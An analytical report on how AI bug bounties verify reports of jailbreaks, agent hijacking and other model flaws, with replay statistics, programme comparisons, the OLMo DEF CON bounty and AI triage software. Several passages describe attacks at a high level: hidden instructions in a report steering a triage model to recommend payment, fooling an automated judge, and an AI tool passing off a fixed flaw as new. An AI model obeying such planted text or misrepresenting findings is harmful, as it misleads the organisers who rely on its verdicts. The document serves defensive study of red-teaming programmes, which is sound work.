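In this hypothetical example, a valid flaw works in 50 per cent of runs, and a fraudulent reporter claims the same rate for an attack that works in only 20 per cent. Runs are independent, and for now the organiser can always tell whether each one succeeded.

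| Runs | Successes required | Valid reports accepted | Misrepresented reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 59% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 7 | 94% | 8.7% |
| 50 | 17 | 99% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 50 | 54% | Almost none |
| 100 | 35 | 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

With 20 runs and a pass mark of 10, the organiser catches 99.7 per cent of misrepresented reports (d) but also rejects 41 per cent of valid ones (f). Lowering the pass mark to 7 reduces f to about 6 per cent, but it also reduces d to 91 per cent.

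More runs can reduce both errors only if the pass mark lies between the two success rates. If the organiser requires success in half of all runs, a flaw that works half the time has about an even chance of passing, however many times the organiser tests it. With 100 runs, such a flaw passes 54 per cent of the time, slightly less often than with 20.

OpenAI requires an attack to hijack a user's agent at least half the time, but does not specify the number of runs. If triagers ran each attack 20 times and required 10 successes, an attack would need to work about 65 per cent of the time to have a 95 per cent chance of passing. An organiser that wants to accept flaws with a 50 per cent success rate should therefore set the pass mark below 50 per cent and tolerate a few weaker attacks getting through.

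The number of runs needed depends on how much the fraudster exaggerates the attack's success rate. About 25 runs are enough to tell an attack that works 50 per cent of the time from one that works 20 per cent of the time, with an error rate of around 5 per cent in each direction. To tell 50 per cent from 40 per cent, the organiser needs roughly 270 runs. But the smaller exaggeration also does less harm, so the extra tests may not be worth running.

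Triagers can stop a test as soon as its result is certain. In the test that requires 7 successes in 20 runs, they can stop at the seventh success or the fourteenth failure. Stopping early doesn't change either error rate, and it reduces the average number of runs to 14 for the valid flaw and 17 for the misrepresented one.

Mistakes by the person or program judging the answers do more damage. Suppose the judge labels one in ten harmful answers harmless and one in ten harmless answers harmful. The valid flaw still appears to work half the time, because the mistakes cancel out. The misrepresented attack appears to work 26 per cent of the time instead of 20, and its chance of passing the 7-in-20 test rises from 8.7 to about 25 per cent. The organiser could compensate with more runs, but the judge would have to label those answers too.

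An update to the model has the opposite effect. If it reduces a valid attack's success rate from 50 per cent to 30 per cent, the same test rejects the report 61 per cent of the time. An honest report then looks much like an exaggerated one. The company can avoid this by keeping old versions of the model for testing, or by basing payment on its records of what happened on the day of the report.

A fraudster can also submit the same attack repeatedly. If the organiser tests each submission afresh, an attack with an 8.7 per cent chance of passing has a 60 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten submissions. The organiser should instead combine the results of all ten, but this requires recognising that differently worded reports describe the same attack.

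### What the companies ask for

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all pay for flaws in AI products. OpenAI runs a public safety bounty and a private bounty for biological misuse, which it made an ongoing programme in July (OpenAI, 2026). Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* is the source for the public bounty's maximum reward. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* are the table's sources for Google's current programme.

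| Programme | Pays for | Reward | Evidence required | Who judges | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Up to $7,500 | Hijacks must work at least half the time | OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success | Success on a predefined challenge | OpenAI | Models outside the current round |
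| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 | Detailed answers to a set of biological questions | Anthropic, using an internal rubric | Narrow jailbreaks, ordinary software flaws |
| SecurityWeek on Google | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Reporters must verify the flaw themselves | One panel for security and abuse | Jailbreaks, alignment problems |
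| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws in Copilot | $100 to $30,000 | The flaw must occur on the latest version | Microsoft, at its sole discretion | Harmful content, prompt injection that affects only the attacker |

The open programmes mostly pay for flaws that resemble software bugs. A hijacked agent that leaks a user's email does specific harm to someone other than the reporter, and an engineer can check whether the email left the account. Harmful content is harder to check, and Microsoft sends reports about it to a separate reporting category that doesn't earn a Copilot bounty. Microsoft also excludes cases in which the model only appears to run code. Listing this exclusion warns reporters, who could easily believe in good faith that the code had run.

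Microsoft and OpenAI both pay more for better reports. Microsoft awards $30,000 for the most serious flaws if the report is complete and $3,000 if it isn't. In a separate Microsoft 365 programme for participants in a hacking event earlier this year, it paid between a quarter and half as much for low-quality reports as for high-quality ones. OpenAI's security bounty adds 15 per cent for reproducible proof, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Anthropic's security bounty pays nothing for a report that isn't detailed enough to reproduce.

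The programmes differ most over secrecy. Google requires reasonable notice before a reporter publishes, so that it has time to fix the problem, but describes its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". Microsoft may refuse to pay people who don't follow its disclosure process and may bar them from future bounties. OpenAI's biology bounty and Anthropic's model-safety bounty both require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, the questions, the details of its safeguards and the names of other participants.

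Google has published the most about AI payouts. It began paying for flaws in generative AI products in October 2023. In the first year, it received over 140 reports, acted on about one in six and paid more than $50,000, or about $360 per report received. Google acted on a similar share of reports in its other programmes, so AI reports were not unusually wasteful, though it had excluded the jailbreaks that would have been hardest to judge.

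According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, researchers at an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 filed over 70 reports and earned more than $400,000, or around $5,700 per report. SecurityWeek put Google's total payments for AI flaws at over $430,000 that October, so most of the money seems to have come from this one event. The invited researchers presumably found more serious flaws than the public had. Microsoft's published total is much larger, at over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, but it covers all its bounties, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026).

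### Fixed questions for universal jailbreaks

Defining success in advance avoids many arguments about harm in the two bounties for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and grades how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Before raising the maximum to $35,000, it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

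OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) used a stricter test. A single prompt had to get answers to all ten biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The programme offered $25,000 for the first success and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. The current programme offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its predefined challenge.

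Fixed questions let experts write the marking scheme once and apply it to every submission. They also make it much harder for a reporter to pass off a harmless answer as a dangerous one. But if a jailbreak has to work on every question in the same run, a single replay will often reject a highly effective technique. With ten independent questions, a technique that works on each one 90 per cent of the time would succeed on all ten in only 35 per cent of runs, so a single replay would reject it about two times in three.

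A fixed set of questions can't prevent lucky runs either. A technique that works on each question 80 per cent of the time succeeds on all ten in about one run in nine. Someone who makes 20 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of at least one perfect result to submit, so the organiser still needs to replay the attack. If expert time costs $50 per answer, checking 20 runs of ten answers would cost $10,000. That may be reasonable before paying a $50,000 reward, but an organiser couldn't afford it for every report.

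A sliding scale like Anthropic's makes the payout depend less on one bad answer. OpenAI can also pay for partial success, but the amount is at its discretion, so a reporter can't easily predict what nine successful answers out of ten would earn.

Changes to the model still make reports hard to verify. Anthropic gives participants a free model that matches its latest live model and safeguards, so a reporter could develop a jailbreak on one version and submit it after that version has been replaced. OpenAI gave participants 18 days to finish testing GPT-5.5, announcing on 9 July that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after 27 July.

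Secrecy keeps the questions from spreading and stops working jailbreaks from reaching people who would misuse them. It also prevents a rejected reporter from asking an outside expert whether the grading was fair. Outsiders can't estimate f for these programmes, and even the company will learn of a wrong rejection only if it reviews the report again. A good result also covers only the questions in the set. A company could train its model to refuse those questions while the same technique still worked for other questions.

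### The OLMo bounty

The best public account of judging AI vulnerability reports comes from DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In August 2024, organisers invited people to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged the reports. A successful report had to describe an important problem, support it with evidence and show that the problem contradicted the model's documentation. The panel started with quick checks, returned most reports to the people who submitted them at that stage, and fully reviewed only those that passed. McGregor and colleagues, who include members of the panel, compare each full review to a small peer review.

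Reports were most often rejected because they gave one example of a kind of failure the organisers already knew about. A single bad answer might point to a widespread problem, or the reporter might have picked an unusual case. To keep people interested, the panel introduced a $50 award for an interesting single example and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then realised they could mass-produce single jailbreaks, and at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying $50 for those.

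One security engineer started with single examples and was frustrated when the panel refused them. He earned money from the $50 awards until the rule changed. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. His total of $2,350 was almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small awards, so they recommend keeping limited payments for single examples.

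The organisers' system recorded every prompt and answer, so a reporter could not claim that an attack was reliable while hiding the attempts that failed. Practising in private wouldn't help a fraudster much, because the attack still had to work again under observation. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match the recorded data. McGregor and colleagues say that in a commercial programme they would ban the people who submitted them, although the mismatch alone doesn't show whether those people were careless or dishonest.

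Even a complete record of attempts can mislead if the reporter chooses when to stop. An attack that works 20 per cent of the time will succeed on its first recorded attempt one time in five, and a reporter who stops there can show a 100 per cent success rate. The organiser should therefore set a minimum number of runs before testing starts.

A claim about systematic failure also needs a baseline. Suppose a safeguard's documented miss rate for harmful requests is 5 per cent, and a reporter shows ten misses. If the reporter picked those ten out of thousands of attempts, they prove very little. If they came from a random sample of 50 harmful requests, the miss rate in the sample was 20 per cent, and a safeguard with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would do that badly in fewer than one in a thousand such samples. The reporter therefore has to say how they chose the requests as well as how many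 the safeguard missed.

Someone also has to label each answer as safe or unsafe. The reporting tools gave participants no way to do this, and the automatic scoring caused confusion that outweighed its benefits. McGregor and colleagues call human labelling the most powerful improvement they could make. Reporters would label every answer and the panel could spot-check those labels, though a dishonest reporter could label answers falsely.

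While judging reports, the panel found a mistake in its own setup of OLMo and WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers. The organisers had set WildGuard to prompt OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal directly, which made the system easier to jailbreak than they had expected. A reporter who tested the same two models with a different setting might have got different results without either side being dishonest.

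Some of the most useful reports didn't depend on a success rate. Another participant, with a background in policy research, noticed that OLMo's documentation could be read as supporting its use for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes got it wrong. The organisers changed the documentation to exclude that use. This was much easier than fixing the model, but it helps only users who read and follow the documentation.

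The panel could call on legal specialists and people able to recognise dangerous chemicals. A company with a wider range of users would need many more kinds of expert. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation which can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and making the model refuse such requests. They also doubt that the event would have succeeded without people to talk reporters through their submissions, and this help would be difficult to offer in a large online bounty.

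### Should a flaw have to be repeatable?

A strict reproducibility rule can exclude dangerous flaws that appear only some of the time. If a chatbot gives harmful advice in 1 per cent of a certain kind of conversation, and a million people have such a conversation, about 10,000 of them receive the advice. An attacker may also be able to keep trying, and for some kinds of misuse one success is enough. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 95 per cent chance of working at least once in 300 attempts.

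Rare failures can also do harm without any attacker. McGregor and colleagues cite two cases in which lawyers filed court documents containing precedents that chatbots had invented. They ask whether such cases are the unfortunate but expected result of a known error rate or a sign of a deeper problem. A triager couldn't answer that question by trying to reproduce the invented precedent, because the chatbot might well give a correct one next time.

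Longpre and colleagues favour accepting a much wider range of reports. Their system, FLARE-AI, takes every kind of flaw, including a single incident that has already harmed someone. They base this scope on an earlier proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), and argue that with it the first stage of reporting misses fewer real problems. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions relevant to each case. The reporter can then send the completed report to several developers, security agencies and flaw databases at once, because one flaw may affect many companies' models. There is currently little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to their competitors.

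The organisers favour strictness partly because engineers can't confirm they have fixed a problem unless they can first reproduce it. Google gives further reasons for not paying for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually affect only the reporter's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, so Google can't easily apply its rule of paying the first person to report a flaw. There may also be an unlimited supply of them. A company that paid for every jailbreak could spend a great deal without making its model much safer, as the DEF CON organisers began to find after one day of paying $50 each.

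Rare flaws also take many runs to check. Suppose a reporter claims that an attack works 2 per cent of the time, and the organiser wants to rule out a true rate of only 0.2 per cent. If the organiser runs the attack 300 times and requires at least three successes, it would accept 94 per cent of the claims where the rate is 2 per cent and 2.3 per cent of those where it is 0.2 per cent. This is about as accurate as the better tests in the earlier example, but those needed only 20 to 50 runs.

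The judge also has to be almost perfect. If it wrongly calls 1 per cent of harmless answers harmful, an attack that never works will appear to succeed three times in 300 runs on average, and will pass the test 58 per cent of the time. An automatic judge alone would not be good enough, but experts could remove most of these mistakes at a modest cost by rereading the flagged answers.

These difficulties are a much better reason for strict payment rules than for refusing reports. A company can record a rare failure, combine it with similar reports and look for a pattern without paying each reporter. Microsoft's separate category for harmful content already allows something like this. Google has also said it plans to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other problems outside its bounty. A grant pays for the work in advance, so the company doesn't have to verify each flaw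 before paying, though it does have to choose the researcher well.

Sending a report to more developers costs money even if nobody pays a bounty. If triage costs each developer $300, one careless report sent to 20 developers can use up $6,000 of their time. They could save money by letting one trusted body replay the attack for all of them, but their safeguards differ, so some would still need their own test. Longpre and colleagues have built the reporting system but leave it to future research to measure how it affects the number of reports and the speed of triage.

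## How should an AI bounty set checks, rewards and penalties together?

Suppose a company pays $25,000 for a certain kind of attack on its chatbot, and learning about such an attack is worth $500,000 to the company. It receives 100 reports. Ten are valid and describe attacks that work 50% of the time. The other 90 are fraudulent, because their submitters claim the same success rate for attacks that work only 20% of the time.

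An automated replay first runs each reported attack 20 times, at a cost of $20 per report. An expert then reviews the reports that pass, for $1,000 each. The expert catches 95 per cent of the remaining false reports and never rejects a valid one. The company has to decide how many of the 20 runs must succeed for a report to pass the replay.

If the company requires 7 successes, 94.2 per cent of valid reports and 8.7 per cent of false ones pass the replay. On average, the expert then sees 9.4 valid reports and 7.8 false ones, and lets through 0.39 false reports. If the company requires only 6 successes, the pass rates rise to 97.9 and 19.6 per cent, and it pays for an average of 0.88 false reports. The table also shows two other options.

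| | 7 successes | 6 successes | 5 successes | No replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds paid | 0.39 | 0.88 | 1.67 | 4.5 |
| Valid reports rejected | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Cost of replays | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Cost of expert reviews | $17,200 | $27,400 | $43,300 | $100,000 |
| Lost to paid frauds | $9,800 | $22,000 | $41,700 | $112,500 |
| Lost to missed flaws | $288,300 | $103,500 | $29,500 | $0 |
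| Total | $317,300 | $154,900 | $116,500 | $212,500 |

Lowering the pass mark from 7 to 6 halves the total cost, even though it more than doubles the number of paid frauds. The company spends about $22,500 more on frauds and expert reviews but loses about $185,000 less to missed flaws. A pass mark of 5 lowers the total cost further. The strictest rule costs more than dropping the replay and sending every submission to the expert.

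These results depend on what a flaw is worth. Lowering the pass mark from 7 to 6 prevents an average of 0.37 wrongful rejections of valid reports but adds $22,500 in costs, so it makes sense only if a flaw is worth more than $22,500/0.37, or about $61,000. If a flaw is worth $50,000, the total cost is $57,800 with a pass mark of 7 and $61,800 with a pass mark of 6, so the company should choose 7 and pay for fewer frauds. The best pass mark is 6 if a flaw is worth between $61,000 and about $240,000, and 5 above that until a flaw is worth nearly $1 million. These totals leave out the rewards for valid reports. Wrongly rejecting a valid report saves the company a $25,000 reward, and a company that counts this saving should switch from 7 to 6 at about $86,000 instead.

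Adding runs would help far more than lowering the pass mark. If 100 runs cost $100 per report and the company requires 35 successes, the replay separates the two kinds of attack almost perfectly and the total falls to about $25,000. The company should lower the pass mark only when it can't afford more runs, or when more runs wouldn't help because the program judging the answers keeps making the same mistake.

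### Reporters who know the pass mark

Fraudulent reporters can respond to a published pass mark by improving their attacks. If all 90 raise their success rate from 20 to 30 per cent, the total cost rises to about $233,000 with a pass mark of 6 and to $379,000 with a pass mark of 7, so the lower pass mark is still cheaper.

Lowering the pass mark from 7 to 6 also raises the average earnings from a false report from $108 to $245, so more people may send them. But each additional false report costs the company only about $460 in checks and payments. The lower pass mark would have to attract about 350 false reports beyond the original 90 before the higher one became cheaper.

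The worst response is to fool the program that judges the replay, for instance by getting the chatbot to produce harmless text that the program counts as dangerous. If all 90 reporters learn to do this, every false report reaches the expert and the total is about $318,000. The replay still rejects a few valid reports, so the company should drop it until it has a better judge.

Keeping the pass mark secret would do little to prevent any of this. A higher success rate or a trick that fools the judge helps a fraudster whatever the pass mark is. Secrecy would mainly hurt honest reporters, who couldn't tell whether their findings were good enough to send.

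### Deposits and rewards

With a pass mark of 6, a deposit of about $250 makes the average false report unprofitable. The formula for screening out reports that aren't worth checking gives a deposit of only about $50, because it assumes that the company's checks catch every fraud.

If the $250 deposit deters all 90 fraudsters, the total cost falls from $154,900 to about $113,500. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from valid reports that fail the replay, so the company should lower the pass mark. With a pass mark of 5, the deposit has to rise to about $470, but the total cost falls to about $40,000.

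But each valid report that the $250 deposit deters costs the company about $489,000. The deposit saves $41,400, so it is worthwhile only if it deters fewer than about one valid report in 120. If a flaw were worth $50,000, that threshold would be one in 12. Deposits therefore suit bounties for minor flaws better than bounties for the most serious ones, unless reporters who can't pay have another way to submit reports.

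The company may also be paying too little. If reporters responded to higher rewards as Google's did across all types of flaw, with an elasticity of 0.21, the formula for the best reward would give about $81,000. A larger reward makes each paid fraud more expensive, so the best pass mark rises from 5 to 6. With that pass mark, the deposit needed to deter fraud rises to about $800. A company that raises the reward without changing the pass mark and the deposit will pay for more fraud than it should.

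### Paying later and checking further

The company could pay $5,000 when the expert approves a report and the other $20,000 after its engineers have studied and fixed the flaw. With a pass mark of 6, this saves about $8,800 if the engineers expose half of the frauds that the expert missed. But honest reporters also have to wait. If the delay makes the $20,000 worth 5 per cent less to them, the company has to add $1,000 to each valid reward to keep it equally attractive, which costs $9,800 in total. On these figures, staged payment is worthwhile only if the engineers expose more than about 56 per cent of the remaining frauds.

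The company also has a reason to withhold the second payment, because by then it knows about the flaw and has the fix. The researcher who reported the Injective flaw described a similar problem. A platform could hold the full $25,000 from the start and release the second part on a fixed date unless the company produces evidence of fraud.

A deeper audit might examine the full history of a reporter's attempts as well as the attack itself. With a pass mark of 6, about 8 per cent of the reports the expert approves are false. By the marginal rule, auditing an approved report before payment is worthwhile if the audit costs less than 8 per cent of $25,000, or about $2,060. A $5,000 audit therefore costs more than it saves in rewards. If the company audits one approved report in five at random, it spends $10,700 to avoid $4,400 in fraudulent payments, and the average profit from a false report falls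 only from $245 to $196. Random audits deter fraud much more if anyone they catch also loses a deposit or a valuable account.

They are still useful in small numbers because they show how many frauds the expert misses. Rejected reports need a second look too. About 16 reports will score exactly 5 in the replay, one short of the pass mark. Replaying them once more costs about $320, and the valid ones among them are worth $74,000 on average.

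Larger rewards justify more thorough checks. Given the mix of reports that pass the replay, a $1,000 expert review prevents more than $1,000 in fraudulent payments only if the reward is above about $1,640. The company could pay smaller rewards without a review, but fraudsters would notice and could submit sixteen fakes claiming $1,500 each, which could bring in almost as much as one claiming $25,000. The company should add up what each person claims over several months and review anyone whose small claims reach a large total.

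### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The company can use a group's track record to estimate how likely its reports are to be valid before anybody checks them. If half the reports from an established group were valid, instead of a tenth, the best pass mark for that group would be 3. Almost all the valid reports and about 79 per cent of the false ones would then pass, but the extra expert reviews and paid frauds would cost the company less than losing the valid reports that a stricter mark would reject.

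Somebody could build up a good record with genuine findings, or buy an account that has one, and then use it for a large fraud. Reviewers seem to favour reporters with high reputations, which would make this easier. Zheng and colleagues examined reports that a model trained on past decisions had classified as invalid. Human reviewers had accepted 59 per cent of those from reporters with high reputations and 31 per cent of those from reporters with low ones.

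It's safer to use a reporter's track record to decide which reports to read first. HackerOne's chief executive recommends this in TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings*. She says customers' backlog of unresolved critical flaws grew nearly 29-fold in a year. Her company sells the service she recommends, but the advice is reasonable. A newcomer's report then waits longer but doesn't face a stricter test, though it may never be read if the queue is long enough.

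A company can go further and limit the bounty to invited testers. This saves about $36,800 if it keeps out 80 of the 90 false reports, but the company loses about $489,000 if it also keeps out one of the ten valid ones. Fraud is therefore a poor reason to close a bounty to strangers when flaws are this valuable. A better reason is that testers may see dangerous material, such as the biological questions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes.

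Limits on how many reports each person can send carry the same risk. According to The Ritz Herald's *Only Months After Winning Australia's Most Exclusive Visa*, Apple's submission portal rejected a genuine chain of macOS exploits because the researchers who found it had reached their limit. The article promotes a start-up that sells automated triage, so it is weak evidence that this happened, but any fixed cap could block genuine reports.

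### Software that reads reports

The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. A senior engineer takes 30 to 60 minutes to assess a typical report. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI system that does this for about $2 a report. One model analyses the report in eight stages, and a separate review challenges its conclusions. If the claim seems worth testing, another agent tries to reproduce it on a temporary machine that deletes itself after 30 minutes. A person makes the final decision.

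Elastic says the system agreed with its engineers on 85 per cent of 764 past reports. That figure doesn't show how many valid reports the system would reject. In the hypothetical bounty, where 90 per cent of reports are false, a system that rejected every report would be right 90 per cent of the time and find no flaws. Elastic also tuned the system's rules on its full collection of more than 3,300 reports. If the 764 were among them, the system may do worse on new reports.

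Other figures describe how much work the software does rather than how well it does it. Ng reports that HackenProof uses AI to triage 70 per cent of its submissions without human involvement, and hopes to reach 85 per cent by the end of 2026.

Zheng and colleagues did measure the two kinds of error separately. With similar past reports to compare, GPT-5 caught 86 per cent of invalid reports but rejected 11 per cent of valid ones. If the hypothetical company let such a model reject reports on its own, it would lose about 1.1 valid flaws worth $545,000. More information didn't always help. Giving GPT-5 only the list of products that each programme covered raised the share of valid reports it wrongly rejected from 13 to 23 per cent.

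Models have also been poor at judging how serious a flaw is. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from the bounty platform Huntr, asking for scores on a standard ten-point severity scale. The best result matched the agreed severity level 49.6 per cent of the time, while answering "medium" every time would have matched 39.2 per cent. Every model overestimated the severity of at least 45 per cent of the reports, whatever the wording of the request. When the models saw a worked example first, none recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

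Most of those models are now old, and Feng and colleagues tried a current one, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. One described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. Claude reasoned that an attacker could use this to take over the account, which the reporter hadn't claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. Claude lowered its score to 4.2 after another model rewrote the report to separate what the reporter observed from what they said might follow. Huntr scored the flaw 8.1, and its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 3.5, so it isn't clear which score was right.

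The models often treated "could lead to" as if the damage had already happened. Reporters can exploit this, since rewards usually rise with severity. A form with separate fields makes that harder but, as Feng and colleagues point out, also shows a dishonest reporter exactly where to exaggerate. If software assigns the severity, the company should at least have a person confirm every score that raises the reward.

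If the company uses a widely available model to read reports, a fraudster can also test a fake on the same model and rewrite it until it passes. Suppose the model catches 86 per cent of fakes and each version has an independent chance of passing. A fraudster who tries ten versions would then have a 78 per cent chance of finding one that passes. Real rewrites would resemble each other, so the chance would be lower, but they cost almost nothing to make.

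A check that runs the attack is much harder to fool than one that only reads the report, because better writing doesn't make an attack work. In *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a model's claims about a flaw as hypotheses to test. They describe a deception that reading alone is unlikely to catch, in which an AI tool presents a flaw that has already been fixed as a new discovery. Developers often fix flaws without announcing them, so no public record contradicts the report, but the attack will fail on the current version.

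AI can increasingly run these tests too. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, concludes that by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and patch real software flaws without human help. They could therefore plausibly reproduce ordinary bugs cheaply and reliably, but reproducing a chatbot's answer doesn't settle whether it is dangerous.

An agent that runs strangers' code needs to be isolated, and so does one that only reads their reports, since a report can contain hidden instructions to the model. Elastic's analysis machine never runs untrusted code, and its reproduction machine doesn't need access to the full collection of past reports. This separation limits what a malicious report can steal or damage. Hidden instructions could still lead the model to recommend payment, which is one reason to have a person make the final decision.

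### Planted flaws and planted reports

An organiser can deliberately put a flaw in its own product and offer a prize for finding it. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, show that this can lead people to find more real flaws. Someone deciding whether to search doesn't know if there is a real flaw to find. A planted flaw certainly exists and can be easy to find, so money spent on that prize attracts more searchers than the same money added to the prize for a real flaw. People searching for the planted flaw may also find the real one.

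In one of the paper's examples, two people each have a search cost between 0 and 1. A real flaw exists with probability one half, each searcher has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it exists, and finding it is worth 2 to the organiser, who has only 0.5 to offer in prizes. If the whole sum is offered for the real flaw, people search only if their cost is below about 0.12. If about a third of it is set aside for a planted flaw that every searcher will find, they search if their cost is below 0.22. This raises the chance that somebody finds a real flaw, if one exists, from 12 to 21 per cent, and the organiser's average gain after paying the prizes from 0.088 to 0.111.

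One planted flaw is enough in the model, because the organiser does best by putting all the money for planted flaws into the easiest one. Planting helps when real flaws are likely or valuable and the prize budget is small. In this example, planting stops helping once the budget reaches about 0.94.

The model treats searching as a single decision, so anyone who looks for the planted flaw also looks for the real one. Real searchers could claim the reward for the planted flaw and stop, particularly if an AI tool finds it in minutes. The model also leaves out false reports. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that planted flaws could help with those, because an organiser could prioritise reports from people who had found one. That works only until somebody shares the planted flaw with others. An AI company could reduce this problem by hiding a different harmless phrase in each tester's copy of the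 AI model.

Reporters also need protection from a dishonest organiser, who could claim that a real flaw was the planted one if the planted flaw has a smaller prize. Gersbach and colleagues propose that the organiser publish a cryptographic commitment to the planted flaw before the search begins. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides which flaw was planted and cannot be altered. The organiser reveals the planted flaw when the search ends.

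Planting false reports has a different purpose, which is to test the people who check them. The expert in the hypothetical bounty already sees plenty of fraudulent reports, but the company can't tell when the expert misses one unless it wrote the fake itself. If the expert catches all of 60 planted fakes, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the expert catches at least 95 per cent of similar fakes. At $1,000 per review, the test costs $60,000, nearly three times what the company loses to fraud with a pass mark of 6, so the company should spread it over many rounds.

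Planting fake reports matters most when a deposit has deterred nearly all genuine fraud, because an expert who expects every report to be valid has little reason to keep checking. If one report in ten is planted and a proper check takes $1,000 worth of the expert's time, the expert must lose at least $10,000 for approving a planted fake to make checking worthwhile. The company should also plant some valid reports, or an expert could pass the test by rejecting everything.

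### Paying outsiders to check

*Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) suggests that other hackers could verify and reproduce reports, and that game-like recognition could replace some of the money. The organiser would have less work but more people to reward. It would also have to show an unfixed flaw to strangers. That would be reckless for a flaw worth $500,000 and may be unacceptable for a jailbreak that produces dangerous information.

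An organiser that hires outsiders doesn't know what their time costs or how likely they are to succeed. It can ask each of them and work out the smallest reward they would accept. For example, someone whose work costs $400 and who succeeds half the time needs at least $800 for each success. The organiser can use these minimum rewards to decide how many people to hire and how much to pay them.

Suppose the organiser has $3,000 and three candidates with minimum rewards of $800, $900 and $1,400. It can't hire all three, because an equal share would be $1,000, which is less than the third candidate's minimum. It can hire the first two and offer each $1,400, the third candidate's minimum. Neither can get more by overstating their own minimum, because their pay depends on the third candidate's. Both receive the same offer, so neither envies the other, and if both succeed the organiser pays $2,800,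 which is within its budget.

Paying for success suits people who look for flaws or try to reproduce them, but it is a bad way to pay for verdicts, because someone who correctly finds that an attack doesn't work earns nothing. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026) studies rewards and penalties for yes-or-no judgements that nobody can check directly. Its main condition is that people who follow the rules expect to earn at least as much, after accounting for their effort, as people who don't. This holds on average, so someone could still gain by breaking the rules in a particular case.

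The basic version of that mechanism also assumes that participants have nothing to gain from outside it. In a bounty, the reporter could bribe a verifier with part of the $25,000, or could be one of the verifiers under another name. If a reporter controls a tenth of a large pool of verifiers and the organiser picks three at random, the reporter controls a majority of them 2.8 per cent of the time. Even if the other verifiers never make a mistake, each fake is then worth $700 on average, nearly three times what it would earn if checked by the replay and the company's own expert.
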